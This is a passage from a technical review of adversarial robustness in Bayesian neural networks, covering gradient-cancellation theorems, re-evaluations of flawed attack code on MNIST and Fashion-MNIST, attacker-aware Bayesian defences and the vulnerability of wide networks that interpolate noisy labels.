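For data in a linear subspace, a simpler argument doesn't require infinite width. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a first-layer weight on an always-black pixel doesn't affect the likelihood, so if the prior makes it independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, rotating the coordinates extends this to every direction perpendicular to the data. Gradient descent similarly leaves the first-layer weights in those directions at their initial values.

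If we reverse the sign of all the normal first-layer weights in any network from the posterior, the new network has the same outputs on the subspace, the same likelihood and the same prior density, but the opposite normal gradient. Each network therefore has a partner with the same posterior weight, as the 2020 argument required. The reversal works for all inputs at once, at any width and with any labels.

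The new network's output at x + v, where v is a normal step, equals the original network's output at x − v. Averaging over all such pairs gives

$$\bar f(x+v)=\bar f(x-v)$$

for normal steps of any length. The average is thus a mirror image of itself across the subspace, so wherever it is smooth, its normal slope at the subspace must be zero.

### Steps of finite length

A function with this symmetry can still change on both sides of the data. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on the kernel.

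The squared-exponential kernel gives the most favourable case. It is K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. As Gal and Smith (2018) note in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of sine activations approaches a Gaussian process with this kernel as it widens. By Pythagoras, a normal step v adds ‖v‖² to the squared distance from every training input, so it multiplies every term of the posterior mean by the same factor:

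$$\bar f(x+v)=e^{-\|v\|^2/2\ell^2}\;\bar f(x).$$

The factor is positive, so a normal step of any length doesn't change the sign and therefore doesn't change the predicted class. In the plane example, F₊ falls from 0.5 to −0.5 when an attacker steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). If ℓ = 1 and the posterior mean is 0.5 at the starting point, the same step reduces the posterior mean only to 0.495.

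An attacker who also moves along the subspace gains nothing from the normal part of the step. If x + u + v is an adversarial example, with u tangential and v normal, then so is x + u, which is at least as close to x in ℓ₂ distance. The closest adversarial examples therefore lie in the subspace. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell withstood attacks at every codimension for the same reason.

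ReLU networks give a weaker result. Take an infinitely wide Bayesian network with one hidden layer and no biases, and train it without label noise on two points, (1, 0) with output 1 and (−1, 0) with output −2. The data lie on the horizontal axis. At a height h above the first point, the posterior mean is

$$\bar f(1,h)=1-\frac{h-\arctan h}{\pi}.$$

The slope at h = 0 is zero, as the theorem requires, and a step of 0.1 lowers the output by only about 0.0001. But the output keeps falling and becomes negative at h ≈ 4.49. Far enough from the axis, all inputs get a negative output. A zero gradient on the data therefore doesn't rule out adversarial examples at a finite distance, although the step here is 4.5 times as long as the input.

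Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, a non-Bayesian alternative, avoids the problem. It looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, which with a Gaussian prior amounts to training to convergence with weight decay. Izmailov and colleagues show that the MAP solution sets the normal weights to exactly zero, since they don't help to fit the data and the prior makes small values more probable. The MAP network therefore ignores h. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the Bayesian average of a ReLU network does depend on h, because the random weights on the unused inputs affect the average once those inputs are large enough. For data in a linear subspace, a single MAP network is therefore more robust to large normal steps than the average over all networks, and its normal gradient is also zero.

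### When the data manifold is curved

On a curved manifold, the cancellation can fail completely. Suppose the data lie on the unit sphere and the network uses ReLU without biases. According to *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020), the kernel for one hidden layer then has the form

$$K(x,x')=\|x\|\,\|x'\|\;\kappa(\cos\theta),$$

where θ is the angle between x and x′ and κ is a fixed function. Doubling x doubles K(x, xᵢ) for every training input, and so doubles the posterior mean. In general, the posterior mean at cx is c times its value at x for any positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

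$$x\cdot\nabla\bar f(x)=\bar f(x).$$

At a point x on the unit sphere, the normal direction is x itself. The normal slope of the average therefore equals its output. If the labels are ±1 and the fit is perfect, the slope has size 1 everywhere on the sphere, and more data from the sphere can't reduce it. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) proves the scaling property for deep ReLU networks as well.

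Averaging over the posterior doesn't cancel the normal gradient. ReLU networks without biases all scale in the same way, so every one that fits the data has the same normal gradient, and none has a partner with the opposite gradient. This doesn't contradict the theorem about partners by Bortolussi and colleagues, which assumes smooth, bounded activations, because ReLU is neither smooth nor bounded.

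However, this gradient does not lead to adversarial examples, because moving an input along its radius rescales the output without changing its sign, and the output reaches zero only at the origin. A gradient can therefore be nonzero without any adversarial examples in its direction, and adversarial examples can also exist where the gradient is zero.

Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the cancellation should often hold approximately on curved manifolds, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect the prediction, and a small patch of a smooth manifold is nearly flat. Suppose the training points are equally spaced on a circle of radius R, all with output 1, and the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale ℓ. From any training point, the others lie slightly towards the inside of the circle. Shrinking ℓ reduces this offset among the points that affect the prediction,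 but makes the kernel more sensitive to the offset by the same proportion. As ℓ shrinks, the normal slope therefore approaches −1/(2R) instead of zero, provided the points stay much closer together than ℓ. The suggestion is reasonable for gently curved manifolds, but a more local kernel doesn't make the cancellation exact.

Data elsewhere on a curved manifold can also force a steep normal gradient. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart. Any function that equals +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, including an average of such functions, must therefore have a slope of at least 6.7 somewhere on each radius between them.

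### Is the cancellation Bayesian?

The Gaussian-process proof uses the posterior only to write the prediction as a weighted sum of kernels, and many non-Bayesian methods make predictions of the same form. Kernel ridge regression, for example, finds the function that minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared kernel norm, a measure of how rough the function is. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that this function is identical to the posterior mean when λ = s²/n, so its normal gradient is also zero.

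A single infinitely wide network can also have zero normal gradient without any averaging. In the kernel regime, training a network amounts to regression with the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves this equivalence for a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network whose output starts at zero. In a fully connected network, the tangent kernel also depends only on the three inner products, so the normal gradient is zero if the data lie in a linear subspace.

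This may seem to contradict the worked example with d = 784 and k = 10, where the normal gradient was 0.70 at any width in the kernel regime. The difference is in the initial output. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) describes the trained output as a linear transformation of the initial one plus a fixed term. With squared loss, after complete training, it becomes

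$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where f₀ is the untrained network and Θ is the tangent kernel. The second term is a weighted sum of kernels and has no normal gradient. The gradient of 0.70 comes entirely from f₀, which training leaves in place off the manifold. One can remove it by subtracting f₀ from the output, or by giving each hidden neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that the network starts at zero.

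A deep ensemble, which averages networks trained from different random initial weights, gives the same result in this limit. Since f₀ has mean zero, averaging infinitely many networks removes it and leaves only the kernel term. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) analyses ensembles with these kernel formulas.

A Bayesian network and an ensemble still make different predictions, because they use different kernels. According to *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020), training only the last layer of a wide random network gives the Bayesian mean, while training all the layers leads to the tangent kernel. With either kernel, the normal gradient cancels on a linear subspace.

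Bortolussi and colleagues argue that simpler randomisation, such as retraining on random resamples of the data, can't provide the same protection because it only adds variation along the manifold. This is correct if all the networks start from the same initial weights, since they then share the same leftover normal gradient, but not for kernel regression or for wide networks that start at zero, where each retrained model already has zero normal gradient.

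The distinctive part of the Bayesian method is therefore the spread of the posterior, not the zero gradient of its mean.

### How many networks the average needs

The theorem describes the average over infinitely many functions. Each function in the posterior can still have a large normal gradient, and we can calculate its size for the squared-exponential kernel. The covariance between the normal slope at x and the output at a training input xᵢ is the normal derivative of K(x, xᵢ), which is zero. The data therefore carry no information about the normal slope, and it keeps its prior variance of 1/ℓ² in each of the d − k normal directions. Averaging S independently drawn functions divides this variance by S, so the typical length of the normal gradient is

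$$\|\nabla_{\!\perp}\bar f_S(x)\|\approx\frac1\ell\sqrt{\frac{d-k}{S}} .$$

Take d = 784, k = 10 and an input of length 28 as before, and let ℓ also be 28. For an output of 1, the first-order estimates are as follows:

| Functions in the average | Length of normal gradient | Distance to a flip | Share of input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 25% |
| 500 | 0.044 | 22 | 80% |

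A single draw from the posterior is therefore about as vulnerable as the randomly initialised network in the earlier example. An average of 50 draws is much less vulnerable, but an attacker who knows which 50 functions are in use can still follow the gradient of that average, although each step has less effect.

The cancellation also requires an accurate posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with many weights, so people either draw approximate samples or fit a simpler distribution. The common method that needs the least computation, mean-field variational inference, fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this generally can't keep the normal weights independent of the others. Suppose the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂ and a hidden neuron has input weights w₁ and w₂ with fitted variances s₁² and s₂². Its tangential weight (w₁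 + w₂)/√2 and normal weight (w₁ − w₂)/√2 then have covariance (s₁² − s₂²)/2. Unless the two variances are equal, the tangential and normal weights are correlated, so reversing the normal weights changes the probability of the network and the cancellation is no longer exact.

A Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix doesn't have this defect, but for p weights the matrix has p² entries. For a network with a million weights, that is a trillion numbers.

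The theorem allows any gradient tangent to the manifold, so a Bayesian network that generalises poorly can still have many on-manifold adversarial examples. A zero gradient at x also does not protect against an attack that starts at a random nearby point. In the ReLU example, the slope at height h is −h²/(π(1 + h²)), which is about −0.16 at h = 1, so PGD could start there and follow the slope downwards. Bortolussi and colleagues claim protection only against gradient-based attacks, and the theorem directly covers only the first step of such an attack, starting from a point on the data manifold.

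### Uncertainty away from the data

The spread of the posterior could itself defend the network by making it unsure of inputs unlike its training data. With the squared-exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1, a normal step of length ℓ/2 from a training point that the network fits exactly reduces the posterior mean to 88% of its value there and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.47. A step of length ℓ reduces the mean to 61% and raises the standard deviation to 0.80. The predicted class stays the same, but the functions in the posterior increasingly disagree about it.

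Gal and Smith based an earlier theory on this behaviour. They count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it with high confidence, for instance with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 in a two-class problem. An idealised Bayesian network, in their sense, satisfies two conditions:

- It gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 at every training point, and also at every transformed version of a training point that keeps its class. To do this, the network must share all the symmetries of the data.
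- Its uncertainty about the weights is high everywhere except close to these points. They measure this uncertainty by how much the true label of an input would reveal about the weights, and for a threshold of 0.1 it must exceed 0.325 nats.

They give a short proof that such a network has no adversarial examples. Because the output is continuous, the network stays confident and correct in a ball around each training point. Outside all these balls, the uncertainty condition keeps the predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The network is therefore never confident and wrong.

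Gal and Smith illustrate the symmetry condition with the concentric spheres. If a network's output doesn't change when the input rotates, one training point from each sphere determines its output on both, and the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres can't occur. Unlike the cancellation theorem, this argument applies to curved manifolds, finite steps and attacks along the data manifold.

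The theorem assumes most of what it proves. Its uncertainty condition directly rules out confident predictions away from the data, and Gal and Smith say they haven't proved that an idealised network exists. Continuity also doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the balls. If they are tiny, an invisible perturbation could lower the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.4. This wouldn't be an adversarial example under the theorem's definition, but it would lower robust accuracy because the predicted class has changed. Bortolussi and colleagues add that it is unclear how anyone could check whether a network has all the symmetries of real data.

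Some wide networks violate the uncertainty condition. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 100 multiplies the output of every function in the posterior by 100. The functions agree on the class as much as before, but each prediction is far more confident. If nearly all of them gave the original input a positive score, the average probability for the enlarged input is close to 1, even though that input is nothing like the training data. Biases would change this calculation, but Gal and Smith also warn that the uncertainty of a Gaussian process can grow too slowly, or not at all, depending on its kernel. They leave it to experiments to determine whether any real networks come close enough to the ideal.

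## Are trained Bayesian networks as robust as the theorem suggests?

The cancellation theorem describes an exact average over infinitely many functions, for data in a linear subspace. A trained Bayesian network averages at most a few hundred samples from an approximate posterior, and images don't lie exactly in a linear subspace. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. reported that trained networks are robust despite these differences, still classifying up to 97% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. In 2024, other researchers found errors in the attack code. Under their corrected attack, which also used a larger ε, the networks classified only about 2% correctly.

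### Gradients that shrink under averaging

The experiments approximate the posterior with either mean-field variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape where lower ground corresponds to more probable weights. For each sample, it gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a fixed time and records its final position. In the long run the samples follow the exact posterior, but the method is too slow for large networks.

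The theorem's assumption about the data holds exactly for data on the line x₁ = x₂. For such data, Bortolussi and colleagues measured an average normal gradient of 0.0132 for a network with 512 hidden neurons, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with an assumed label noise of 0.4, compared with 0.1234 for ordinary training. An exact posterior would give zero, so the remaining 0.0132 probably comes from imperfect sampling. If a single sample has about the same normal gradient as the ordinary network, we would expect averaging about 87 independent samples to produce this ninefold reduction. The experiment supports the theorem, and its result can't be due to a failed attack because it didn't use one.

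On MNIST, Carbone and colleagues sampled a network with two hidden layers and about 1.8 million weights. For 1,000 test images, the components of the loss gradient were close to zero when averaged over 100 samples, although the gradients of individual networks were not. These small averages are limited evidence of robustness because FGSM uses only the signs of the average gradient. Averaging 100 independent gradients makes their random part about ten times smaller, but as Carbone and colleagues point out, a tiny gradient with meaningful signs could still produce an effective attack.

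### Attacks that seemed to fail

They therefore attacked 500 images from each data set, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 250 posterior samples per image. PGD took 15 steps from a single starting point. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The percentages of images still classified correctly were:

| Data and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
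| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Monte Carlo | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random changes lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack did. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. That may be true, but it doesn't make the networks robust. The random changes obey the same limit on each pixel, so the first network's robust accuracy on these images can't exceed 85.0%, even if its accuracy under PGD is higher. Gradient masking is the usual explanation when a random search does better than a gradient attack.

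The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues repeats the comparison with a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. It uses 50 posterior samples and a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Bayesian networks were generally more robust than ordinary ones. PGD and a third gradient attack did little better than FGSM.

Both papers also survey more than 1,000 networks of different widths, depths and activation functions, measuring how far FGSM moves the predicted probabilities. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less robust. Among networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate ones were more robust, and so were the wider ones, as the theory predicts. Variational networks showed no clear pattern. The survey used a different ε for each training method, so it can compare trends across methods but not levels of robustness. Gradient masking could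 also explain why the more accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks appeared more robust, because more accurate networks tend to be more confident, and very confident networks have tiny loss gradients.

To address this concern, Bortolussi and colleagues added ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients because it estimates them from how small changes to the input affect the output. ZOO also did much less damage to Bayesian networks than to ordinary ones. But it can fail for the same numerical reason as FGSM. If a probability has rounded to exactly 1, a small change to the input leaves it at 1, so the estimated gradient is zero too.

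### Three faults in the attack

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found three faults that weakened the attacks.

The code averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks, as the formulas in both papers prescribe. But the network's prediction is the average of the sampled probabilities, so an attacker should raise the loss of that average. Let p_w be the probability that network w gives to the correct class, and z_w its raw score for that class. With two classes and S sampled networks, the two gradients are

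$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log\frac1S\sum_w p_w\Big)=-\frac{\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)\,\nabla_x z_w}{\sum_w p_w},\qquad \frac1S\sum_w\nabla_x(-\log p_w)=-\frac1S\sum_w(1-p_w)\,\nabla_x z_w .$$

Suppose the attack has already pushed one network's p_w down to 0.01, while a second network's p_w is 0.5. The averaged gradient on the right gives the first network about twice the weight of the second. The gradient on the left gives the second network about 25 times the weight of the first, which is sensible because the attack can barely lower the first network's p_w any further.

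The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network already outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.085. The loss then ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity.

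The third fault was numerical. The networks' raw scores were so large that the gradient was exactly zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. The rescaling therefore helped the attack find adversarial examples without making the network easier to fool.

With these corrections and 40 steps of PGD, the Monte Carlo network classified 2.19% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with the reported 97.0%. The variational network classified 0.07% correctly, compared with the reported 93.8%. Without an attack, the two networks classified 95.89% and 97.35% of digits correctly, respectively.

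### How much of the difference comes from the radius?

The figures of 97.0% and 2.19% are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues attacked with ε = 0.3, three times the original radius. On MNIST, ε = 0.1 allows an ℓ₂ change of up to 2.8, and ε = 0.3 allows up to 8.4. Part of the drop may come from the larger radius, and Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure for the original network at ε = 0.1.

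Feng and colleagues also re-examined a Bayesian network that Zhang and others proposed as a defence in 2021. The original attack on it used a single randomly chosen network instead of the average prediction, and its PGD steps were so long that each one jumped to the edge of the allowed region. Correcting the attacks at the same radius of 0.16 lowered the measured robust accuracy from 44% to 24% under FGSM and from 11% to 4% under PGD.

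Fashion-MNIST provides stronger evidence. Three of the six researchers who wrote the original papers also co-wrote a 2021 paper with others. Its code contained the first two faults and gave a Monte Carlo network 40% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%. Their own Monte Carlo network scored 6.73% at the same radius, whereas Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for theirs. The architectures differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the faults.

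Bortolussi and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The February 2024 revision of their paper, which came two months before the re-evaluation, links to a different code repository from the one Feng and colleagues quote, so the re-evaluation doesn't directly cover the revision's new results. However, the revision's formula for FGSM still averages gradients.

### Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack

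Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. Besides the two methods above, they tested dropout, which switches off random neurons and averages the results, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over outputs instead of weights. Each PGD step used 10 posterior samples, and each prediction averaged 100. Without an attack, every network was at least 92% accurate. Under PGD, the percentages were:

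| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57 | 6.73 | not tested |
| Dropout | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary training | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

The first two columns are for a four-layer convolutional network, and the third is for ResNet-18, a larger standard architecture. The Bayesian networks had no advantage, and the ordinary network did slightly better on the two smaller data sets.

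A modest advantage would not show, though, when every network scores close to zero. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with smaller radii. Robust accuracy then varied widely with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks still had no clear advantage. These results are stronger evidence against the near-complete robustness reported in 2020 than against a small benefit.

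On CIFAR-10, the function-space network looked more robust than the ordinary one under FGSM, a one-step attack, with 44% accuracy compared to 24%, but PGD reduced both to about 5%. This casts doubt on later claims that rest on one-step attacks. For example, *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 for a Bayesian method that uses fewer computing resources, but tests it only with FGSM.

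### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

A Bayesian network that misclassifies an attacked image might still be uncertain about it, which would help to detect the attack. An earlier experiment by Smith and Gal, on photographs of cats and dogs, seemed to show this, but Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance once they corrected two errors in the code. The code contained the same double softmax, and another error had made the noisy comparison images almost identical to one another.

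In their own tests, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the attack fools the classifier every time, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. Their attack, PGD+, first causes a misclassification and then raises the network's confidence. On MNIST, dropout scored 27%, mean-field variational inference 20% and function-space inference 18%, so these networks assigned less uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on MNIST, better than chance, but only 41% on Fashion-MNIST. A more accurate posterior may therefore help with detection, even though it didn't help with classification.

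Attackers can also target only a network's uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a variational network that make it less certain about digits and more certain about images that aren't digits. Such attacks defeat a system that relies on uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

### What the failure means for the theory

Feng and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics of the infinite limit. They conclude that it doesn't explain the robustness reported for finite networks, because that robustness was not real. Correcting the attack doesn't contradict the cancellation theorem either. For data in a linear subspace, the pairing of networks with opposite normal weights also applies to the average probability, so the correct attack's gradient would also have no normal component at the start.

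The failure therefore lies in applying the theorem to trained networks, which can go wrong for several reasons. Images of digits and clothing don't form a linear subspace, and the theorem allows any gradient along the data manifold. The theorem also describes the gradient only at points on the manifold, but an ℓ₂ change of 8.4 is large. Gilmer and colleagues' hypothetical error set could be reached from a digit with an average change of 6.59.

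The proof doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, although Bortolussi and colleagues say that it extends to them. A convolutional kernel compares two images patch by patch, so its gradient can weight the patches of a training image differently, and the reweighted image need not lie in the subspace that contains the data. But the corrected attack also defeated the fully connected networks of 2020, which don't have this problem.

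Poor sampling may also have prevented cancellation. To produce each sample, Feng and colleagues followed the particle for 20 steps of length 0.001. With the usual settings, a weight that the data barely constrain moves by about 0.02 per sample. Because the random pushes partly cancel, it moves by only about 0.2 over all 100 samples. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, as in their mean-field variational networks, all the samples share nearly the same values for such weights. Averaging the samples would then remove little of the leftover gradient, and the experiment would be better evidence about sampling with limited computation than about the exact posterior.

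A closer test of the theorem would project the digits onto a linear subspace, as Melamed and colleagues did, and sample a small fully connected network until its unconstrained weights cover the prior. It would then attack the network only at right angles to the subspace.

### Putting the attacker into the model

Other Bayesian methods include the attack in the probability model instead of relying on cancellation. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause. For a linear model w·x, the worst perturbation of ℓ₂ norm at most ε increases the error from |y − w·x| to |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖. Every training sample therefore adds a penalty for large weights.

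This changes what the data can determine in the plane example, where the weights (½ + c, ½ − c) fit the line for every c. Their squared length is ½ + 2c², so the penalty favours values of c near zero. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the assumed label noise and ε are both 0.1. Among the weights that fit the line, the normal slope has a standard deviation of 1 under the ordinary posterior, no matter how many samples there are. Under the robust posterior, it falls to 0.1 with 99 samples. Individual functions thus become less sensitive to steps off the line, and the protection no longer depends on averaging them. The paper also proves bounds on the error under attack for new data, but mainly for linear regression.

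Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend the idea to neural networks and to uncertainty about the attacker. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over changed inputs x′, given the clean input x and the network's weights w. During training, the probability of a label becomes an average over these changed inputs:

$$p(y\mid x,w)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,w)}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big].$$

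The defence reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation and one keeps only the best setting of the weights. A second version of the defence trains on clean data and acts at prediction time. It compares a suspicious input with the stored training images, estimates which of them an attacker could have altered to produce it, and averages the predictions for those images.

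They tested small convolutional networks with mean-field variational inference on MNIST. Under 50 steps of PGD with an ℓ₂ radius of 2, the percentages of correct classifications were:

| Defence | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87 | 14 |
| One-step attacks with random noise added | 96 | 67 |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97 | 70 |
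| Attacks from a second neural network | 96 | 60 |
| Comparison with stored training images | 89 | 81 |

Modelling the attacker clearly helped compared with no defence. Its advantage over adversarial training is less certain, because that baseline scored only 44% against a one-step attack, the kind it had trained on. Training on multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did, would have given a stronger baseline. The radius is also small, since an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 allows an ℓ₂ change of 2.8. The highest score under PGD needs particular scrutiny, because comparing an input with stored images could mask gradients, and all the attacks in the main tests use gradients.

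These tests also don't show whether Bayesian averaging contributes anything, because every network in them is Bayesian. Zimmermann's *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) compared a Bayesian network with an ordinary one, both adversarially trained, on the STL-10 photographs. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.035, the Bayesian network appeared to lead by 37.6% to 30.6%, but each step of the attack used only one random sample of its weights. When Zimmermann averaged the gradient over several samples, the Bayesian network's score fell to 30.3%. Training it against this stronger attack raised its score to 31.2%, but Zimmermann considered its lead over the ordinary network too small to be significant.

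## What happens when a very wide network fits noisy labels exactly?

The theory so far has assumed correct labels, but real labels contain errors, and an overparametrised network can fit those too. If the data fill the input space, so that no direction leaves the data manifold, the zero-loss lemma implies that a network that matches the true function everywhere is safe from attack. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that a very wide network that fits noisy labels exactly is still vulnerable, and that more data make it more vulnerable. They also proved that the same network is about as robust as any method can be if training stops early enough.

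### The best achievable adversarial risk

The n training inputs Xᵢ are spread over the cube [0,1]^d, with a density that is nowhere close to zero or infinity. The dimension d stays fixed as n grows. The labels are Yᵢ = f\*(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where f\* is the true function and ξᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Hou and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a fitted function f̂ as

$$R(\hat f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big],$$

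where the average is over training sets and test points X. This compares the output at the attacked input with the true value at the original one. Even f\* itself therefore has a positive risk. If it has a slope of 1, an attacker can change its output by ε, and the risk is ε².

Now let f\* have smoothness s, which means roughly that its derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. For the hardest functions of this kind, the lowest risk that any method can achieve is of the order

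$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The term in ε comes from how much f\* varies within the attacker's reach, and no amount of data can remove this term. The term in n is the usual error of estimating a function from n noisy samples, and it is present even without an attacker.

### Why stopping early works

A wide network in the kernel regime attains this rate if s exceeds d/2. Hou and colleagues consider ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, an initial output of zero and squared loss. Training stops at time

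$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)},$$

where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

The proof splits the attacked error into two parts:

$$|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)|^2\le 2\,|\hat f(X)-f^*(X)|^2+2\,|\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)|^2 .$$

The error under attack has two parts, the error at X and the change in the network's output between X and the attacked input. Earlier results on early stopping show that the first part is small. For the second, the largest squared change within a distance ε, averaged over X, is at most a constant times ε^(2 min(1,s)) times the squared Sobolev norm of f̂, which measures how rough f̂ is overall. Gradient descent learns smooth patterns quickly and rough ones slowly, so this norm stays bounded up to time t\*, however large n is. Stopping at t\* has much the same effect as ridge regression with a penalty of about 1/t\*.

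In practice nobody knows s, and t\* depends on it. For kernel ridge regression, Hou and colleagues give a procedure that chooses the penalty from the data and loses only a logarithmic factor, but they don't give one for the stopping time.

### An exact fit puts the noise within reach

If training continues to convergence, the network becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest kernel norm that passes through every training point. Its output at Xᵢ is therefore the noisy label f\*(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ. A ball of radius ε around a test point contains about nε^d training points, up to a constant that depends on d, and an attacker can move the test point to whichever of these has the worst noise.

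For N independent Gaussian noise values, the largest square is about 2σ² log N when N is large. Hou and colleagues use this growth to prove that, once nε^d is large enough,

$$R(\hat f_\infty)\;\ge\;D\,\log(n\varepsilon^d),$$

where D is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n.

Take n = 10⁶, d = 2 and ε = 0.01. The ball has an area of about 0.000314, so it holds about 314 training points, and 2 log 314 is 11.5. The worst squared noise is therefore near 11.5σ². (This formula is slightly too high at such an N; the exact average for 314 Gaussian values is 9.8σ².) The table compares this with the early-stopped network for s = 1.5, leaving out the unknown constant in the early-stopped rate:

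| Samples n | Training points in the ball | Worst squared noise, 2σ² log N | Early-stopped rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 31 | 6.9σ² | 0.0011 |
| 10⁶ | 314 | 11.5σ² | 0.00035 |
| 10⁷ | 3,142 | 16.1σ² | 0.00016 |
| 10⁸ | 31,416 | 20.7σ² | 0.00012 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds about 4.6σ² to the interpolant's risk, while the early-stopped rate falls towards ε² = 0.0001. Eventually the interpolant has a higher risk than a function that outputs zero everywhere, since no attack can change that function's output and its risk stays bounded.

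The proof assumes only that the function passes through every training point. It doesn't require the function to have minimum norm or the network to be in the kernel regime, so the bound also holds for a feature-learning network that fits every noisy label exactly.

The risk grows without limit only if the noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is. Noise spread evenly between −√3σ and √3σ has the same variance, but its square never exceeds 3σ², so the risk levels off above zero. Classification is similar. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, a ball with 314 training points contains at least one wrong label about 96% of the time, and a classifier that fits all the labels makes a mistake at that point.

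The theorem also applies only after very long training. Hou and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound for every training time above n^(6/d+1), which is 10²⁴ in the example with a million samples. In that example t\* is about 4,000, and the theorem doesn't describe what happens between the two times. The threshold is so high because two training points that are very close together have similar kernel values, and gradient descent is slow to fit different noise at each.

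### Why the zero-loss lemma doesn't apply

The lemma assumes that the network matches the true function f\* at every point of the data distribution. The interpolant fits noisy labels at n points, so it cannot match f\*. If two training points 0.001 apart have noise of 2σ and −2σ, a function that passes through both must change by about 4σ between them. More data bring such pairs closer together, which makes the slopes steeper.

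With noisy labels, the lowest possible expected squared error over the whole distribution is σ², which f\* attains. A network can reach zero training loss only because it has enough parameters to fit the noise in a finite sample.

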